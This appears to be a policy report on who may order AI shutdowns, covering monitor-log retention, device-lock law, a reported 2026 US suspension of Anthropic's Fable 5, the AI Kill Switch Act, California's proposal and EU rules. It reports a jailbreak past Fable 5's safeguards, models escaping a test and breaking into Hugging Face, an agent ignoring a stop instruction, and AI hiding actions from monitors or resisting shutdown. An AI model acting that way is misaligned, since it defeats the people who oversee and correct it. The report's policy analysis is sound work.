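A stolen signing key can also let malicious software in. The thieves who demanded in 2022 that Nvidia remove its mining limiter also stole and leaked certificates that Nvidia used to sign software. Criminals then used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept some drivers signed with them. A company can limit this damage by using a different key for each product, so a thief who steals the key for a speaker cannot use it to update a phone.

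A monitor's logs are valuable to thieves because they may contain things people would tell nobody else. Anthropic retains data from Fable 5 for 30 days. Such records let a provider investigate attacks and recognise someone who has split a dangerous question across several conversations. But a thief could also steal questions about an illness or a divorce that a user asked four weeks earlier.

Suppose a million people each make ten requests a day. A provider that keeps every request for 30 days holds 300 million at any time. Anthropic measured a flag rate of one in 2,000 requests on an earlier model. At that rate, a provider that kept only flagged requests would hold 150,000. A leak of the smaller store would do much less harm, but the store would have no record of the attacks that the monitor missed.

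Courts can also override a deletion date. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. This is a reason to run the monitor inside a trusted execution environment that discards each conversation after checking it, since a provider cannot hand over text it never stored. The provider would then have no records to review for false alarms. It could let users submit a blocked conversation when they appeal, but people who successfully misuse the model would have no reason to submit theirs.

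### What the law lets an owner change

In the United States, breaking a digital lock can be illegal even for the machine's owner. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It also prohibits supplying tools made for that purpose. Ross Anderson warned in 2003 that the law would protect trusted-computing chips from people who tried to break them.

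Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the US ban on bypassing digital locks. The current exemptions, which run from October 2024 to October 2027, allow people to unlock phones, smart televisions and voice assistants to run other lawfully obtained software, and to bypass locks when repairing consumer devices. They cover bypassing a lock but not supplying the tools to do it. It may therefore be legal for an owner to revive an abandoned assistant, even though selling a kit for that purpose may be illegal.

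The Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office had found that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their online platforms, such as their power to close accounts, rather than from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. An exemption would not have given researchers access to a model on someone else's server.

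Software licences can give owners stronger rights than the exemptions do. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), published in June 2007, covers programs whose authors choose it. A company that sells a consumer device containing such a program must provide "installation information", meaning the methods and keys an owner needs to install and run a modified version. This requirement does not apply if nobody, including the maker, can change the software after sale. The company also need not support a modified device, and may refuse it access to a network if the changes seriously harm the network or break its rules.

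This GPLv3 clause nearly settles who controls the machine, but only for the software it covers. Linux, which Android is built on, uses version 2 of the licence, which has no such clause. Companies can also avoid GPLv3 programs, and a developer who wants a monitor to resist the device's owner would have to, because the clause requires companies to let owners replace any GPLv3 program in the monitor.

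The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, sets security requirements for most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those later duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

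The Act requires manufacturers to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This resembles Schoen's distinction between an attack on the owner and a change the owner wants. The Act does not give owners a right to install whatever they like, and manufacturers could still lock the operating system. But it gives them little support for claiming that EU security law requires them to treat the owner's changes as attacks.

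The Act normally requires manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Automatic security updates must be on by default where appropriate, with an easy way to opt out. Manufacturers must also release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which would help owners who want the fixes but not the AI assistant.

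A manufacturer that is closing and can no longer meet these duties must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. The Act sets no minimum notice period and does not require the company to refund buyers or release the code that would keep their devices working.

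## Who may order a shutdown, and under what law?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign user. Anthropic responded by turning the model off worldwide. The government apparently used export-control powers, which Congress did not write with consumer chatbots in mind. Lawmakers in Washington and officials in California have since proposed rules on who may order such a shutdown and why.

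### An order that could not be aimed

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern on a Friday. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and that officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, helped draft it. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed where the letter came from.

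The terms of the directive are known mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. An IP address gives a rough location, but the order depended on citizenship, and a German student in Boston looks like any other user there. The only sure way to comply was to disable both models for everyone, which Anthropic did within hours.

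Checking passports would have taken time and forced users to identify themselves to a chatbot. It would also have let some foreign users through. If the check wrongly passed 1% of them, 100,000 out of every 10 million would still have had access, in breach of the order.

The shutdown worked technically because Anthropic ran the models on servers and had not released the weights, so nobody else had a copy to run. But it also cut off people the government did not intend to stop. Anthropic said the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, points out that the UK lost access without warning, and that relying on American AI therefore carries a risk for the whole economy.

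In late June the government became more selective, letting more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Admitting a list of known organisations is much easier than excluding a nationality from a service that anyone can join. That approach suited Mythos 5, which already had a small group of vetted users, but it could not have restored access to a consumer product like Fable 5.

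### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 law. These rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign person there, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country.

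An agency normally has to propose a rule and invite comments before enforcing it. The Bureau can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately subjects the company to a licence requirement. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

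Whether the order was lawful depends partly on what it treated as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| What the government might control | How well the export rules fit | Whom the control would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Best, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who can get at them, but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers |
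| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably well, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software | Every foreign user |

Anthropic's account of the letter fits the last of these, which has the weakest legal footing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's classifiers were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. The legal question therefore depended on how well the classifiers worked, which the two sides disputed.

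### One jailbreak, two accounts

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. As Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and called the order a reluctant last resort.

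Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It added that the US government had helped test the safeguards before launch.

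The two accounts agree that someone bypassed the safeguards and differ mainly on how much that mattered. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports Sacks on that point. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of the danger, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests of other models. The government could reply that the bypass might lead to more serious misuse, and Fable 5 shared its underlying abilities with Mythos 5. But the government published no evidence that anyone had used the bypass for anything worse.

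There were also reasons to suspect the government's motives. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard would have given outsiders some way to check whether they did.

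Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models to look for weaknesses. The company also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which might help to settle the next dispute. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He did not say what that alignment requires, so another company could not tell from this episode how to avoid a similar order.

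### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order a shutdown, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It would also require large AI companies to build the means to carry out such an order.

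Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

Suspending a pattern of use is the most interesting of these, because an order could target what people do with a model instead of who they are. An official worried about Fable 5's ability to find software flaws could have told Anthropic to block only that kind of request. The order would still depend on a classifier to recognise the pattern, and in June the government complained that the classifier did not work well enough.

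The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill uses an existing term, "deployment corrections," for these responses, which closely match the milder steps a provider can take on its own servers. But the Secretary doesn't have to adopt them, so the final rule could require only the four basic capabilities.

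Two thresholds limit which companies the bill covers. Developing the AI system must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also be covered if it earns enough. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so the bill's scope could change a good deal without a new vote in Congress.

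### What would count as an incident?

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

| Covered incident | Must anyone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | No |
| Conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
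| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

The definition of loss of control is broad. Its examples include an AI that subverts a monitor or gains access to its own weights, but other incidents can qualify. Read literally, it could cover the agent that went on deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop, if the model behind it was large enough. The Secretary would be unlikely to shut down a model over deleted email, and the bill requires any action to be proportionate, but officials looking for a reason to act against a company would probably find some incident that fits.

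The definition covers only incidents that have already happened, so the Secretary could not order a shutdown because of a predicted danger. The June suspension would probably have failed this test. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a weakness, and nothing in the public record suggests that Fable 5 had pursued a goal of its own or caused $100 million in damage. But nothing in the bill makes its procedure the only lawful one, so the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter if the bill had been in force in June.

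The bill is also unclear about accidents during a company's own tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill exempts structured testing, which it defines as taking place in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could argue that the models were being tested, and the government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. The bill would be stronger if it stated that the exemption ends when a system escapes.

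### What happens after an order

A company that receives an emergency order must obey it as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did, tell users and operators how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary then checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress. Because the company must keep the weights, it could not comply by destroying the only keys to them.

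The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not pause the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the process can take up to a week. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, and it does not require the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed.

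The bill gives users notice of a shutdown order but no right to challenge it, even if the company fails to appeal in time. A clinic that depends on the model, for example, would learn of the order but could not contest it. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from AI, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year would take in $100 million a day, and might decide that paying the fine was cheaper than shutting down. The more serious threat to a company of that size is a court order to comply, which the Attorney General could seek.

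### What the bill would miss on a user's own device

The bill assumes that a company controls users' access to the model, which is true of a chat service but not of a model that people have downloaded. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, which includes running an open-weight model at home. If a large company released a model's weights and also hosted the model, it would have to be able to shut down the hosted version but not the downloaded copies.

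Models that come with a phone are a harder case. Apple lets apps use its on-device model through a programmatic interface, so the definition might reach it. But the model is far too small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the size of Apple's, and an assumed 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

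If a rented chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $3 an hour, the training run would cost about $375,000. Experiments and failed runs would add to that, but the total would have to be more than 200 times as high to reach the bill's threshold.

Leaving small models out is sensible while they remain much weaker than hosted ones. But the $100 million threshold is based on cost, and a model that costs that much to train today may cost a tenth as much in a few years and be just as dangerous. The bill directs the Secretary to consider a model's capabilities, and how its developer releases the weights, when updating the definitions. The Secretary could use this to cover open-weight developers, but they cannot shut down other people's copies. A shutdown duty would therefore in practice ban them from releasing the weights.

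Congress has little time left to pass the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### California asks for a shutdown power of its own

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

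Two years later, on 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise him on changes to the law, including whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organisation regularly check that it works. The order did not itself require companies to build one.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended requiring companies to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

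CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the company would have the first chance to contain a system that has gone wrong, and the state could intervene if it refused. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it.

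This improves on the federal bill in several respects. It lets the state act before harm occurs, sets a standard for the evidence, and provides for the order to end. After each order, the state's emergency office would have to investigate what went wrong and update its guidance. But "imminent" will be hard to apply, because officials would have to predict what an AI system is about to do, perhaps within hours, using evidence largely from the company they want to stop.

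California also wants companies to practise shutdowns. The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) reports that the shutdown plans would involve cloud providers and cover stopping training runs, disabling agents and cutting off users. Independent testers would regularly check that a model cannot resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but has no provision for testing it before an emergency.

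The testers may be less independent than they sound. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. Assigning auditors looks more useful, because a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

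Emergency powers are also of little use if officials hear about an emergency too late. Developers in California currently have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same period as in the federal bill. According to *Al Bayan*, the report would cut this to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. An agent can do a lot in 48 hours, but a shutdown order could still make a difference at that point. No reporting deadline helps until the company notices the problem, and the executive order mentions agents that had hacked other companies undetected for months.

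The report has the same weakness as the federal bill. According to *Al Bayan*, it acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A state order could also have the same problem as Commerce's June letter. By the executive order's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so an order from Sacramento could turn off a service in Paris or Nairobi. Choosing the least restrictive measure should help if officials consider the effect on people outside the state.

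None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to write "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

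### Europe's stop button and Britain's export law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to allow effective human oversight. Where appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The system's maker must build this control, and the organisation that uses the system must assign someone who knows when to use it.

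A bank employee could use such a button to halt a credit-scoring system that had started rejecting everyone from one town. The article would do little for someone using an assistant at home, because most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems. It also does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

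Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that runs chat assistants, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can do this where it considers it "necessary and appropriate", and has had enforcement power since August 2026. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion, 3% is about $1.1 billion, equal to about 55 days of the American bill's maximum daily fine.

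The Commission's power to have a model taken off the market suits a slow problem better than an emergency. The provider normally has a right to be heard first, and the Commission can hold talks with it before asking for anything. The standard for using the power, "necessary and appropriate", is also vague.

In Britain, as in the United States, the government's existing powers come from export law. According to Mondaq, the Export Control Act 2002 doesn't mention AI but covers software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. The Act is mainly meant to stop dangerous technology from leaving the country, so it is poorly suited to stopping a British company from running a dangerous model in Britain. An MP has proposed an amendment to a forthcoming law to deal with the risk that an AI system escapes human control.

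| | Who decides | On what evidence | How narrowly | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension | US Commerce Department | A security concern that the letter did not detail | All foreign nationals on paper; every user in practice | No public procedure; the company and the government negotiated |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | In proportion to the incident, down to a single account | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court; an appeal to the Secretary does not pause the order |
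| California's proposal | State officials, if the company does not act | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | The least restrictive measure that works | A court, which can suspend the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgement | One system in use | The organisation can restart it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Whatever makes the step "necessary and appropriate" | One model in the EU market | A hearing first, then the EU's courts |

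### Would a shutdown law do more harm than good?

Lieu defends his bill by arguing that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so companies need a way to stop them and the government needs clear authority to order a shutdown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and far more likely to use it wrongly or cause unforeseen problems.

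He is probably right about speed, because an attack may be over by the time a company has noticed it, reported it and received an order. The duty to build a switch is easier to defend than the power to order its use, since the company's own engineers can use an existing switch within minutes. An outside order matters mainly when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act, the case California's proposal singles out.

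Thierer's worry about abuse is also reasonable, but the June suspension weakens it as an argument against legislation. The government turned off a leading AI model without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill would leave officials with that power and no public standard of evidence for using it. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a process. To achieve this, the bill would have to prevent officials from using export controls to get around its limits, and the current text does not.

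Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so the sponsors had evidently written it before the disclosure. They could still have used the extra time to settle how the bill treats a system that escapes from a test.

Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. A particular danger of a shutdown rule is that people will take a working switch as a sign that the product is safe. A company could pass every test of its switch and still sell a model that gives terrible medical advice. California reduces this risk somewhat by also asking for independent tests of the model.

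Some who accept the need for a shutdown power still think the proposals leave too much open. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to bring frontier AI under national-security control whatever critics say. He fears it will end up in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that spread power out as well as concentrate it.

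The companies do not reject all government control. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that made another sudden order less likely, and large companies can afford assessors more easily than small ones. But requiring an outside assessment would also have helped the government in June, because Anthropic would have found it hard to dismiss an independent finding that the jailbreak was dangerous.

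An emergency may not leave time for an assessment. A law could let the government order a short shutdown without one, but require an independent finding to extend it. A provider can similarly let one keyholder stop a service for a day and require several to keep it off. Under a 72-hour limit, the June suspension would have ended on the evening of 15 June unless an assessor had confirmed the danger. It lasted 18 days. Three days is still a long time for a clinic or small business that depends on the model, so the law would also need to let the company move its customers to an older version in the meantime. Anthropic's users could switch in June because the order did not cover its other models.
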